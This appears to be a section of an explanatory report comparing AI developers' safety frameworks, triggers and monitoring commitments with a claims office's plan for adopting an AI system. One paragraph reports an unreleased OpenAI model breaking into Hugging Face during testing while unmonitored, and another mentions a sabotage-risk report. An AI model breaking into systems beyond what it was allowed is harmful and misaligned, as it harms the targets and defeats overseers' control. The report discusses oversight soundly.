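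Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do, on the grounds that the least careful developers would set the pace if more careful ones paused. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, it commits to delay highly capable models when it has a significant lead, or when its competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, including its plans for monitoring the risks. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported.

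One of Anthropic's thresholds includes a forecast. The company will treat AI research as automated if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. It has revised this definition twice since February and says the definition has been hard to apply. The office's trigger of 82 files is much easier to apply because anybody can count files, but it concerns a far simpler question.

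OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect" against catastrophic risks. The introduction to the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes tracking and preparing for dangerous capabilities. The Decoder reports that this version separates risks with established safeguards from those that OpenAI is still studying, and adds reports on how well the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison, finds the new structure more sensible but objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The same objection would apply to an office's plan to "launch when the system is reliable."

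In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning runs on its most capable models, which takes about 20% more compute. Triggers therefore need a margin for error in measuring capability, as well as for later progress.

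OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September. Anthropic had taken a similar step in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but it found this increasingly hard to establish and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

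Both companies acted without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold. This guards against treating a dangerous model as safe, which is the worse mistake for a developer. For the claims office, the worse mistake is cutting staff for a system that doesn't work, so it waits to cut jobs until it can rule out a success rate below break-even.

OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue such training on a leading model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release to customers. These stages resemble the office's silent trial and limited rollout.

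### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, according to its drafters in *AI Act Documents*. A claims office that buys a model has no duties under it. Signatories commit to create, implement and update a safety framework, and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle.

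The code also calls for forecasts. METR (2025) published a template framework, drawn primarily from the safety chapter. In its section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers", a developer estimates when its models will reach the next levels of risk. A regulator could collect these estimates and later compare them with what happened, much as the office scores its staff.

Regulators have also begun to look beyond pre-release tests. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office and signatories discussed how information on real-world use could complement those tests.

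### Signs that the process is failing

| Sign | Likely cause | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise but results on live claims stay flat | The files no longer resemble the work, or reviewers are the bottleneck | Draw new files and time the reviews |
| Every file passes | The test has become too easy, or the grading too lenient | Add unsolved files and have outsiders regrade a sample |
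| Nobody has scored a forecast | No one owns the log, or the questions were too vague to settle | Rewrite them with a test, a threshold and a date |
| The office tested one version and bought another | Purchasing staff never saw the record of the configuration | Rerun the files on the version it bought |
| A trigger changes just after a result | Someone with a stake in the project controls the test | Restore the old trigger and move ownership |

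The mismatch between the tested and purchased versions is the easiest to miss, because both may carry the same model name. The office tested two configurations, which scored 45% and 60%. If the board were given the 60% score without its token limit, and the purchasing team then bought the standard plan, the office would expect to come within a minute of breaking even on each claim but would lose almost 18 minutes. The audit team can prevent this by attaching the configuration record to the purchase order and running about 20 files on the delivered system before anyone uses it. So few files would not reveal a small difference in success rates, but the transcripts would show attempts stopping at 200,000 tokens.
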